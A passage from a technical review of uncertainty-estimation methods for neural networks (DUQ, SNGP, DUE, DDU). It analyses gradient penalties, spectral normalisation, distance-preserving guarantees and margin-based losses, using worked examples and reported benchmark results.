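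Another problem is that the code and the paper weight the penalty differently. The paper sums the classification loss over the classes, whereas the code averages it without also dividing the penalty by the number of classes. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 in the code therefore corresponds to 5 in the printed objective with ten classes, and to 50 with a hundred. Moving the code from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 without lowering $\lambda$ would make the penalty ten times as strong relative to the classification loss. This could explain some of the failures with more classes, but it is only a guess. The groups that reported them may have used different code, and Liu and colleagues built their successful version in their own software framework.

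Batch normalisation also interferes with the penalty. The code computes the penalty while batch normalisation is using the averages of the current batch, so a change to one image slightly changes the scores of all the others. Because the code takes the gradient of the scores summed over the whole batch, each image's gradient mixes its effect on its own scores with its effect on the other images' scores.

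Suppose a network only subtracts the batch average from each input and multiplies the result by $w$. In a batch of 128, raising one input raises its own output at a rate of $127w/128$ and lowers each of the other 127 outputs at a rate of $w/128$. These changes sum to zero, so the computed slope is zero whatever $w$ is. The penalty therefore stays at $\lambda$ and does not affect how $w$ is trained. At test time, when fixed averages replace those of the batch, the slope is $w$. In a real network the later layers are not linear, so the cancellation is only partial. It is unclear how much this distorts DUQ's penalty in practice.

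### Why the same penalty can stabilise a GAN

Researchers add gradient penalties to GANs to make training more stable. Rosca and colleagues call smoothness of the critic an "indispensable stabilizer" of GAN training, whichever objective is used. They also mention that penalising the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input improved stability in hierarchical variational autoencoders, another kind of generative model.

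A small game shows what the penalty does. The real data are a single point at 0, the generator places its point at $\theta$, and the critic is $D(x) = \psi x$. The critic is trained to score the real point above the generated one, so each step subtracts $\eta\theta$ from $\psi$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The generator is trained to raise its own point's score, so each step adds $\eta\psi$ to $\theta$. The solution is $\theta = \psi = 0$, but the parameters spiral away from it because each simultaneous step multiplies $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ by $1 + \eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from the solution grows about 145-fold in a thousand steps.

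Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\psi^2$, which pulls the critic's slope towards zero, acts like friction. Over many steps, the distance to the solution shrinks by an average of about 4.6% per step. Mescheder and colleagues proved in 2018 that penalties with a target of zero make standard GAN training converge in this way. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) extends the analysis to a variant in which the critic compares real and generated images in pairs. This variant does not always converge without a penalty, but the paper proves that it does with zero-target penalties on both real and generated images if training starts close to the solution. *Generative Models as Distributions of Functions* (2021) adapts the penalty on real images to a critic that treats an image as a set of points, because such critics can have very large Lipschitz constants and make training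 unstable.

The target of 1 that DUQ borrowed is less suitable for this purpose. Even when the generator has reached the real point, the penalty pushes the critic's slope $\psi$ towards 1 or $-1$, which moves the generator away again. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* gives this as the reason the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues does not lead to convergence. While the generator still has something to learn, however, the critic's gradient at generated images must not be too small, because the generator learns only from that gradient, as Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas point out.

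Much of the contrast arises because a classifier is not trained against an opposing network. The penalty therefore has no circling to dampen and only adds its own steep terms to the loss. DUQ trains well on ten classes without the penalty, provided that weight decay holds the centroids in place.

The optimiser probably matters too. Gulrajani and colleagues used a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10$, twenty times DUQ's on CIFAR-10, but they trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so even a very large gradient changes a network weight by no more than a few ten-thousandths. DUQ's public code uses ordinary gradient descent with momentum, whose updates grow in proportion to the gradient. Training DUQ with both optimisers at several penalty weights would show how much of the instability comes from the optimiser.

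### What each remedy gives up

The table gives a first test of the usual remedies on the one-weight example. Each calculation starts from $w = 5$ and uses the printed formula with $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, unless the table states otherwise. A remedy that fails here could still help a real network in other ways.

| Remedy | First three steps from 5 |
|---|---|
| None | −7, 26.6, −1,853 |
| Smaller penalty weight, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 3.80, 3.29, 2.97 |
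| Penalty on the length, not its square | 4.80, 4.61, 4.43 |
| Gradient clipping at 1 | 4.95, 4.90, 4.85 |
| Finite differences | −7, 26.6, −1,853 |
| One-sided, excess squared | −7, 26.6, −1,853 |
| One-sided, excess not squared | 4.75, 4.51, 4.29 |

The simplest remedy is a smaller $\lambda$, but this weakens the constraint. Close to the target, the remaining error shrinks by 2% per step at $\lambda = 0.05$, compared with 20% at $\lambda = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, detection of house numbers improved with $\lambda = 0.5$, and a $\lambda$ small enough to prevent the loss from exploding might lose some of that improvement.

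Raising $\lambda$ gradually avoids part of this drawback. In the example, one step at $\lambda = 0.05$ brings the weight from 5 to 3.8, which is already below the danger threshold for $\lambda = 0.5$. But the schedule adds settings to tune, and it helps only if the steep slopes occur early in training. It also leaves the feature extractor almost unconstrained at first. If the extractor discards information about the input then, the penalty may not restore it, because the penalty has little or no effect where the scores are flat.

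Penalising the length of the gradient rather than its square makes the penalty non-smooth, because the length has a kink at zero, just as $\lvert w \rvert$ does. Code that computes the length as the square root of a sum of squares can return NaN there, because the square root has an infinite derivative at zero. DUQ can reach this point whenever an image is so far from all the centroids that every score rounds to zero. The public code avoids the NaN by using PyTorch's built-in function for the length, which returns a derivative of zero there. However, the penalty then does nothing to increase sensitivity for an image with completely flat scores.

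Gradient clipping shrinks any update whose total size exceeds a limit, which stops the loss from exploding whichever formula the penalty uses. The public code does not use it. Clipping also shrinks the classification part of the update by the same factor. At $w = 5$ the penalty's derivative is 240, so clipping at 1 would leave the classification loss with less than 1/200 of its normal influence. A few very steep images could therefore dominate the update for a whole batch. Clipping also slows the return to the target, which takes about 80 steps in the example.

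Finite differences estimate the slope by moving the input a short distance $\delta$ and dividing the change in the output by $\delta$. This saves memory and time because it avoids differentiating through a gradient. For $f(x) = wx$, however, the estimate is exactly $w$, so the penalty is the same as before and the loss can still explode. Kernel scores lie between 0 and 1, so a single score cannot change by more than 1. With $\delta = 0.1$, its estimated slope therefore cannot exceed 10, however steep the real one is. But the estimate misses changes that happen within a distance shorter than $\delta$, and it measures only one direction at a time. A random direction among the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image captures on average only $1/3072$ of the gradient's squared length. The resulting noise would probably cause the same difficulties as Hutchinson's estimator did in van Amersfoort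 and colleagues' experiments.

The table shows that a one-sided penalty diverges exactly like the two-sided one if it squares the excess, since a weight of 5 is above the target in both cases. The DUQ paper's one-sided formula is stable because it doesn't square the excess. Researchers could make the same change above the target and keep a separate penalty on gradients below it, which would preserve the push towards sensitivity that a purely one-sided penalty gives up.

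## Does limiting each layer work better than penalising gradients?

A gradient penalty acts only at the points where training computes it, and DUQ's penalty measures the slope in only one direction at each point. A limit on each layer's weights applies to every input and every direction. SNGP, DUE and DDU all set such a limit with spectral normalisation. In re-runs on CIFAR-10, they detected house numbers at least as well as DUQ and lost less accuracy. They also trained much faster in the re-runs that measured training time. However, the guarantee that motivated this approach doesn't cover the image networks used in those re-runs.

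### Spectral normalisation step by step

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant. The constant has no effect on distances, so the layer's largest stretching factor depends only on $W$ and is called the spectral norm of $W$. An exact calculation at every training step would be slow, so the methods estimate it by power iteration:

1. Take a random vector $u$ of length 1.
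2. Compute $W^\top u$ and rescale it to length 1. Call the result $v$.
3. Compute $Wv$. Its length is the estimate $\hat\lambda$, and the rescaled vector becomes the new $u$.

Each multiplication brings the vector closer to the direction that $W$ stretches most. If $W$ stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, starting from equal parts of both gives an estimate of 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. The software keeps $u$ from one training step to the next, and the weights change little in between, so Liu and colleagues found one round per step sufficient.

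Spectral normalisation then shrinks the matrix if the estimate is above a chosen limit $c$, called the coefficient:

$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} \dfrac{c}{\hat\lambda}\,W & \text{if } \hat\lambda > c,\\[4pt] W & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The ReLU that usually follows has a slope of 0 or 1, so it adds no stretching.

This rule ensures smoothness but not sensitivity. With $c = 1$, the matrix in the example ends up with stretching factors of about 1 and 1/3, so changes in the second coordinate affect the output less than before. Even a matrix of zeros satisfies any limit, so sensitivity has to come from the architecture.

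### Why a residual block keeps inputs apart

A residual block computes $f(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose that $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\alpha < 1$, and let $d$ be the distance between two inputs $x$ and $x'$. Their outputs differ by

$$f(x) - f(x') = (x - x') + \big(g(x) - g(x')\big).$$

The first bracket has length $d$ and the second has length at most $\alpha d$. If they point the same way, the total length is at most $d + \alpha d$. If they point in opposite directions, the second can cancel at most $\alpha d$ of the first. Therefore

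$$(1-\alpha)\,d \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,d.$$

The condition $\alpha < 1$ is necessary because $g(x) = -x$ has a stretching factor of exactly 1 and makes every output zero. Liu and colleagues state the result for $\alpha \le 1$, but the lower bound is zero when $\alpha = 1$.

The bound excludes two failures that a gradient penalty allows. Turning $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1, 0)$ would require $g$ to be $(0, -x_2)$, which has a stretching factor of 1. Folding the number line into $|x|$ would require $g$ to have a slope of $-2$ for negative inputs.

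The bounds multiply across a chain of blocks and soon become very loose. The table shows the range of factors by which ten blocks can change a distance.

| $\alpha$ | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, two inputs that are 1 apart could end up 58 apart, while two others that are 1,000 apart could end up less than 1 apart. A distance-based uncertainty estimate could then rank them in the wrong order without violating the guarantee. These extremes require every block to shrink or stretch the same difference as much as it can, which is unlikely in a trained network, but the theorem allows it. A smaller $\alpha$ narrows the range but keeps each block close to the identity, with little freedom to learn.

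An extremely tight guarantee would be undesirable for images, because an extractor that preserved distances between pixel values exactly would be no better for measuring novelty than the raw pixels. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together favour a more meaningful distance. But the bounds apply equally to pixel noise and to a meaningful change of the same size, so any preference for meaningful differences must come from training on the labels.

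### Three output layers for the same kind of extractor

SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. An exact one would compare each input with every training example. SNGP instead passes the features $h(x)$ through a layer of $D$ random cosine waves:

$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos\big(W_0\, h(x) + b\big).$$

Random draws fix $W_0$ and $b$ before training begins. The product $\Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x')$ is then close to the RBF kernel between the two feature vectors, so inputs with similar features have similar $\Phi$. Each logit is $\Phi(x)^\top \beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ is a learned vector of weights for class $k$, and its variance is

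$$\Phi(x)^\top \Sigma_k\, \Phi(x), \qquad \Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i \Phi_i^\top.$$

The sum is over the training examples, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ for example $i$. Suppose that 1,000 examples have the same $\Phi$, a vector of length 1, and each has $p_{ik} = 0.9$. The variance for another input with the same $\Phi$ is $1/(1 + 1000 \times 0.09) \approx 0.01$. For an input whose $\Phi$ also has length 1 but is perpendicular to theirs, the variance is 1. To make a prediction, SNGP draws ten sets of logits with the calculated means and variances and averages the resulting probabilities, which requires only one pass through the feature extractor.

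With a fixed number of waves, enough training data will cover every direction of $\Phi$, including those that distant inputs use. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. SNGP was very uncertain in the gap when trained on a thousand points, but as confident there as on the data when trained on a million points from the same distribution.

DUE, their own method, avoids this with inducing points, a small set of learned points in feature space that stand in for the whole training set. Its uncertainty in the gap was similar at both sizes. On CIFAR-10, DUE needed only ten inducing points, and 1,000 did not improve accuracy. DUE initialises the points by clustering the features of 1,000 training images, then trains them together with the kernel and the feature extractor.

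DDU keeps the ordinary softmax layer and loss. After training, Mukhoti and colleagues make one pass through the training set and fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, using their mean and covariance. The density of a new feature vector under these Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is, measures how familiar the input is. DDU flags the input as OOD if the density is low, and otherwise uses the softmax entropy to judge whether it is ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues use both the Gaussians and the softmax because one set of Gaussians generally can't give the best density estimate and the best class probabilities at the same time.

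### Image results

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN's house numbers, all with the same type of Wide ResNet. Results are averaged over five runs in the DUE paper and 25 in the DDU paper. Training time is relative to the softmax network. The DDU paper's comparison does not include training time, but fitting Gaussians adds only one pass through the data.

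| Method | Accuracy, DUE paper | AUROC, DUE paper | Training time, DUE paper | Accuracy, DDU paper | AUROC, DDU paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 96.2% | 0.932 | 1× | 95.98% | 0.944 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 1× | 96.04% | 0.940 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 | 1× | – | – |
| DDU | – | – | – | 95.97% | 0.979 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.967 | 5× | 96.59% | 0.977 |

DUQ had AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.937 in the same two experiments, so SNGP detected house numbers about as well as DUQ. SNGP was also more than a percentage point more accurate and, in the DUE paper's timings, took less than a third as long to train. DUE and DDU detected house numbers better than DUQ, but they also differ from DUQ in their output layers and losses. These comparisons support the methods as a whole, but they can't show that spectral normalisation is a better regulariser than a gradient penalty.

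SNGP was not reliably better than an ordinary softmax network in either re-run. It was 0.008 ahead in one and 0.004 behind in the other, and both differences are smaller than their uncertainty. Liu and colleagues had reported much better results, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which combines the share of flagged inputs that are truly unfamiliar with the share of unfamiliar inputs that the method flags. SNGP scored 0.990 against SVHN, compared with 0.964 for an ensemble of ten and 0.781 for the ordinary network. Every method except the ordinary network scored at least 0.960, so the ensemble is the more useful comparison. SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the ordinary network and 38.1 for the ensemble.

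The uncertainty score may explain part of the disagreement. The re-runs used the entropy of SNGP's predicted probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues used

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{\,\text{logit}_k(x)}},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes, logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, so the entropy is the same. But $u$ is 0.01 for the first pair and 0.19 for the second. Liu and colleagues found that this score worked better for distance-aware models, because the size of the logits can reflect distance from the training data.

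DDU's gain on SVHN was much smaller on other networks. Its AUROC was 0.948 on a ResNet-50 and 0.955 on a ResNet-110, compared with 0.938 and 0.931 for softmax. On the Wide ResNet, it also raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 0.894 to 0.913. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-O, a set of images of unfamiliar objects that researchers selected because classifiers label them with high confidence. DDU's AUROC there was 0.594, which is close to chance, compared with 0.507 for softmax and 0.555 for the better of two scores from an ensemble of three.

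DUE can also predict quantities, which DUQ's class-by-class loss does not allow. van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on a benchmark from the Infant Health and Development Program, where the task is to predict how much each child benefits from a treatment. When the 10% of cases with the most uncertain predictions went to an expert, DUE's typical error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when a random 10% went to the expert. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 0.76 and 1.14. DUE's extractor had three residual layers, no convolutions and a coefficient of 0.95, so its residual blocks matched the theory much more closely than those of the image networks did. The comparison did not include a version of DUE without spectral normalisation.

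### The language results

Liu and colleagues also added SNGP to pretrained BERT and tested it on the same 150-service task as DUQ. The training data contained only requests that fit one of the services, but the test also included 1,500 that fit none, which the model had to recognise.

SNGP's AUROC was 0.969, compared with 0.897 for ordinary BERT. Its AUPR was 0.880, compared with 0.757 for ordinary BERT and 0.862 for an ensemble of ten models. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.4 percentage points for SNGP and 2.4 for ordinary BERT. SNGP took 17 milliseconds per prediction, while ordinary BERT took 10 and the ensemble took 84.

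This is SNGP's clearest gain over an ordinary network, but it is weak evidence for the residual-block argument because the residual-block bound doesn't apply to most of the network. Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation, with $c = 0.95$, only to the dense layer that processes BERT's summary of the sentence. They didn't normalise the transformer layers because they thought that pretraining already made BERT preserve distances well and that further constraints might reduce accuracy and calibration.

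### Where the guarantee fails

The most obvious problem in the image networks is that the coefficient is too large for the lower bound, which requires $\alpha < 1$. SNGP used $c = 6$ for its Wide ResNet, DUE used 3, and DDU used 3 in an experiment on digits. A limit of 3 allows $g(x) = -x$ again, so a block can output zero for every input. Each block in DUE's network also contains two convolutions. If each convolution can stretch distances by a factor of 3, $g$ can stretch them by a factor of 9, which gives the block an upper bound of 10 and ten such blocks an upper bound of ten billion.

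The researchers chose these values because smaller ones reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues recommend trying 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest coefficient that doesn't reduce accuracy. This is easier than choosing a gradient penalty's weight because it needs no unfamiliar images. It makes the constraint as strict as accuracy allows, but that may still be too loose to prevent feature collapse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and wonder whether another mechanism explains the good results.

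They suspect that large coefficients are needed partly because the method does not control convolutions precisely. Power iteration can be exact for dense layers and for convolutions that act on one pixel at a time. For larger convolutions, DUE and DDU use an approximation that, according to van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives a lower bound on the exact value, so the layer can stretch distances by more than $c$.

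Batch normalisation causes another problem. For each channel, it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$. Its largest stretching factor is therefore

$$\max_i \left|\frac{\gamma_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)_i}}\right|.$$

SNGP limits the convolutions but not batch normalisation, which can also scale up its input. In ordinary Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation scaled 95% of channels by a factor above 1, with factors of up to about 12. Where batch normalisation directly follows a convolution, it can undo the limit completely. If spectral normalisation halves the convolution's weights, the standard deviation of its output also halves, and batch normalisation restores the original scale by dividing by that standard deviation.

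DUE closes this gap by limiting batch normalisation in the same way, which keeps the upper bound for the whole network finite. This may also cause instability, because the limit depends on a running estimate of each channel's variance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues average this estimate over many batches to reduce the noise.

Downsampling removes the lower bound even if every other layer has one. A Wide ResNet reduces the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features, and no map into fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, describe a way to find images that are far apart but have nearly the same features. At any image, at least 2,432 independent directions leave the 640 features unchanged to first order. The method takes a short step of length $\varepsilon$ in one of these directions,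 finds such a direction again at the new image, and repeats until the steps add up to a distance $C$. Each step changes the features by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and there are $C/\varepsilon$ steps, so the total change is proportional to $C\varepsilon$ and can be made very small by shortening the steps.

Standard ResNets lose more information than necessary when a residual block halves the resolution. The block must also shrink the copy of $x$ that it adds back, and it does this by keeping only the top-left pixel of each two-by-two patch. Mukhoti and colleagues averaged all four pixels instead. They also used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.01 rather than setting them to zero. Both changes make the features more sensitive, but neither restores the guarantee, since many different patches have the same average.

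### What survives downsampling

Smith and colleagues proposed replacing the bi-Lipschitz guarantee with a weaker property, that the network preserves distances between the low-frequency parts of images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up its broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine texture and sharp edges. A convolution that moves two pixels at a time is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by the removal of every second row and column. This removal makes some fine patterns indistinguishable from coarse ones, but the coarse patterns survive intact if a filter removes the fine ones first. With this filter, downsampling doesn't destroy the distances between low-frequency parts if the residual blocks preserve them.

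The proof follows the content at each frequency through a block. Convolutions, additions and batch normalisation don't move content between frequencies. A ReLU does, because it sets parts of the image to zero, but it tends to spread the content across frequencies. If the difference between two images has more content in the low-frequency band than in any other band of the same width, the ReLU can't increase the low-frequency part of that difference. So when $g$ has a stretching factor below 1, it also shrinks low-frequency distances, and the block $x + g(x)$ can't reduce them to zero.

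The theorem still requires a coefficient below 1, and the difference between the two images must be mainly low-frequency in the input and in every intermediate layer. Smith and colleagues could not prove that the second condition holds in the intermediate layers, so they tested it on small Wide ResNets. On FashionMNIST, 86% of the inputs met the condition, but only about 18% to 25% of the feature maps after the first two blocks did.

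The conclusion held far more often than the assumption. The next table gives the share of cases in which $g$ shrank low-frequency distances between FashionMNIST images, averaged over 25 random seeds.

| Coefficient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 95% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| No spectral normalisation | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

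These results help explain why coefficients of 3 and 6 can work, but they weaken the case for spectral normalisation. An unconstrained network had the property almost everywhere, so the property may come more from residual connections and ordinary training than from the limit on the weights. The test shows only that some of the distance is preserved, not how much. It also compares familiar images with each other, whereas feature collapse concerns the distance between familiar and unfamiliar images.

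Smith and colleagues also searched deliberately for failures, using a version of the walk described above that needs less computation. They found images far from the original with nearly the same features, even when they allowed only low-frequency changes. Adding a filter after every block to remove high frequencies stopped the low-frequency failures, which fits the theorem, but greatly reduced accuracy. The property therefore seems common among natural images but is not guaranteed for all inputs.

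Even where it holds, the property preserves only coarse differences. Halving the resolution twice leaves a 32-by-32 image with the detail of an 8-by-8 one. A Wide ResNet then averages each channel over all positions to produce its 640 features. By the same reasoning, this last step would preserve only differences in each channel's average. That may be enough to recognise house numbers, but not a new type of object that differs from a familiar one mainly in detail.

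The earlier comparison of DUE with and without its constraint does not settle this question either, because the unconstrained network was a VGG-19, which has no residual connections.

### Reversible networks and singular-value bands

A reversible network avoids downsampling and builds every layer so that the input can be recovered from the output. For example, a residual block $y = x + g(x)$ with $\alpha < 1$ can be inverted by repeating the step $x \leftarrow y - g(x)$. With $g(x) = 0.5x$ and $y = 3$, the sequence 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 approaches the correct input, 2. A whole network of such blocks can be bi-Lipschitz, including the lower bound that ordinary image networks lack.

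The guarantee has major drawbacks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues write that reversible networks use considerably more memory and can be difficult to train. The output for a CIFAR-10 image must keep all 3,072 dimensions, so if DDU fitted Gaussians to these outputs, each class's covariance matrix would have 9.4 million entries instead of about 410,000. The features also retain all the variation irrelevant to the label. Reversible extractors did not work well on images in the DUQ experiments.

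Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, instead penalise layers that shrink any direction too much. A neural process predicts outputs for new inputs from a set of examples, and theirs judges the similarity between inputs by distance in feature space. A weight matrix has a set of singular values, which are its stretching factors along perpendicular directions. Spectral normalisation limits only the largest, $\sigma_{\max}$. The new penalty also covers the smallest, $\sigma_{\min}$:

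$$\sum_{\text{layers}} \max(0,\, \lambda_1 - \sigma_{\min})^2 + \max(0,\, \sigma_{\max} - \lambda_2)^2.$$

The new penalty is zero when all of a layer's singular values lie between $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. A matrix that keeps $x_1$ and deletes $x_2$ has singular values of 1 and 0. It satisfies spectral normalisation with $c = 1$, but with $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ the new penalty adds 0.25 to the loss. Unlike spectral normalisation, the penalty doesn't rely on residual connections to keep the network sensitive to changes in its input. Calculating the singular values exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimate the largest and smallest with five to ten rounds of an iterative method. For a 640-by-640 matrix, this takes a few million operations instead of a few hundred million.

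Venkataramanan and Denzler report that their model gives better-calibrated uncertainty and better separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, in both regression and classification. The model also adds a second set of latent variables to the standard neural process, so these results don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

The lower bound also depends on the activation functions. ReLU is unsuitable because it sets all negative values to zero. Leaky ReLU has a minimum slope, but if that slope is 0.01, each layer can still shrink a difference a hundredfold. Venkataramanan and Denzler also list softplus and ELU as suitable, but both flatten out for very negative inputs, so they have a positive lower bound only over a limited range. The penalty also can't preserve every difference between inputs when a layer reduces the number of dimensions. A matrix that maps 3,072 values to 640 has only 640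 singular values, and even if all of them lie within the band, changes in the other 2,432 directions don't affect the layer's output.

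## Can a boundary or margin constraint take the penalty's place?

A boundary or margin constraint can partly replace the penalty, sometimes with less computation, but none of the usual ones makes a feature extractor both smooth and sensitive. Researchers use "margin" and "boundary" for three different constraints, which the table gives in their simplest form.

| Constraint | Condition on the training examples | Data it needs |
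|---|---|---|
| Class margin | $f_y(x) - f_i(x) \ge m$ for every wrong class $i$ | Labelled familiar examples |
| Closed boundary | $\lVert h(x) - c \rVert \le R$ | Familiar examples, without labels |
| Score gap | $E(x_{\text{in}}) \le m_{\text{in}}$ and $E(x_{\text{out}}) \ge m_{\text{out}}$, with $m_{\text{in}} < m_{\text{out}}$ | Familiar and unfamiliar examples |

Here $f_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $h(x)$ is the feature vector, $c$ and $R$ are the centre and radius of a sphere, and $E$ is a score that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs.

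### From an output margin to an input margin

The class margin in the table is measured in the network's outputs, so a single forward pass gives it exactly. The distance from an example to the decision boundary in input space is much harder to compute. As the earlier example of margins and accuracy showed, a large class margin doesn't guarantee a large distance if the logits change quickly with the input. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) gives the general reason: a network distorts distances as it maps inputs to later representations.

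The Lipschitz constant determines how much distance a given lead guarantees. Let $M$ be the correct logit's lead over the next highest, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the vector of logits. If the input moves by $\delta$, the two logits change by amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ that satisfy $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le L^2 \lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The lead shrinks by at most $|a_1| + |a_2|$, and this sum is largest when the two changes are equal, at $\sqrt{2}\,L\lVert\delta\rVert$. The predicted class therefore can't change as long as

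$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this bound and turn it into a training method. They choose a distance $\kappa$ that every training example should keep from the boundary, and add $\sqrt{2}\,\kappa L$ to every wrong logit before computing the loss. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, the first belongs to the correct class, and $L = 2$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the wrong logits become 4.41 and 2.41. The correct logit is still the largest, so the example is at least 0.5 from the boundary.

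The method estimates $L$ from the layers' stretching factors, including those of batch normalisation. This takes about as much computation as adding one example to each batch, and it avoids the extra backward pass that a gradient penalty requires.

The loss limits the ratio of $L$ to $M$ but does not limit $L$. If training doubles all the logits, both quantities double and the guaranteed distance stays the same. If the required distance is too large, the loss also has a trivial solution. With two classes and $\kappa = 1$, if no network can give any example a lead of more than $0.5L$, the adjusted lead is at most $0.5L - 1.41L$. This is negative, so every network that responds to its input has a higher loss than one with constant outputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become optimal when $\kappa$ is extremely large.

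On SVHN, Tsuzuku and colleagues' 16-layer Wide ResNet classified 96.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.3% for the same network with ordinary weight decay. When an attacker could alter each image by a distance of 0.5, their network's accuracy was 55.1% and the weight-decay network's was 21.0%. A penalty on the layers' spectral norms gave 20.4% under the same attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the penalty's poor result partly to batch normalisation, which cancelled the limits on the other layers, as it can with spectral normalisation.

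### A margin computed from a gradient

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate the input margin directly. Near $x$, the difference between two logits changes by at most the length of its gradient per unit of distance. Extending that slope in a straight line gives an estimated distance to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$:

$$\tilde d_{ij}(x) = \frac{|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla_x f_i(x) - \nabla_x f_j(x) \rVert}.$$

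With a target distance $\gamma$ and correct class $y$, each wrong class then contributes

$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma + \frac{f_i(x) - f_y(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x f_i(x) - \nabla_x f_y(x) \rVert}\right)$$

to the loss. A correctly classified example adds nothing once its estimated distance reaches $\gamma$, and a misclassified one adds $\gamma$ plus the distance back to the boundary. The same formula works at a hidden layer if the layer's output replaces $x$.

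The margin loss is closely related to a gradient penalty. Maximising the ratio of lead to slope is equivalent to maximising the lead while holding the slope at 1, and Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas derived gradient penalties for GANs from that equivalence. However, the margin loss limits the slope only relative to the lead, and it never penalises a slope for being too small.

Exact training on this loss would need second derivatives, as DUQ's penalty does. Elsayed and colleagues avoid them by recomputing the denominator at every step and treating it as a constant when they update the weights. On MNIST, this approximation barely changed accuracy and saved a lot of memory. With this approximation, training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy, whereas the gradient penalty made DUQ's training almost four times as long.

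The shortcut also removes the direct pressure towards smoothness. Suppose a network has one weight and its lead is $wx$. The slope is then $w$, and the true margin is $x$ for any positive $w$. With $x = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, the exact loss is 1 and changing $w$ can't reduce it. Treating the denominator as a constant makes the loss seem to fall as $w$ grows, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes $w$ from 1 to 1.1 and then to 1.19, while the margin stays at 1. Real training did increase the estimated margins, with an average input distance on CIFAR-10 test images of about 100, compared with about 70 under cross-entropy. The targets $\gamma$ in those runs were between 5,000 and 20,000, far above the distances the network reached, so they served only to keep pushing the margin up.

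The estimate can be badly wrong where a function is curved. If the lead is $\tanh(x)$, an example at $x = 3$ is 3 from the boundary, but the formula gives about 101 because the function is nearly flat there. A network could therefore satisfy the loss by flattening out around the training examples without moving the boundary. For a similar reason, Tsuzuku and colleagues reject gradient size as a measure of robustness and require an upper bound.

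Flat regions are also a problem for stability. When an example is on the wrong side of the boundary and the gradient is close to zero, its estimated distance and its loss become very large. Elsayed and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator of the distance estimate and cap the loss. The cap limits the loss, but a capped loss no longer depends on the weights, so the example stops contributing to training while its loss is above the cap.

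The margin loss didn't reduce accuracy on clean data. Both it and cross-entropy reached 99.4% on MNIST, around 90% on CIFAR-10 with the main network, and 78% on ImageNet. The margin loss did better than cross-entropy under harder conditions. With 80% of the MNIST training labels replaced by random ones, accuracy was 96.4% with the best margin loss and 93.9% with cross-entropy. On ImageNet, under a fast attack that used the network's own gradients, accuracy was 44% and 33% respectively. Margins at several layers did better than a margin at the input alone in all these tests. Elsayed and colleagues did not test whether the networks recognised unfamiliar inputs.

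### Angular margins

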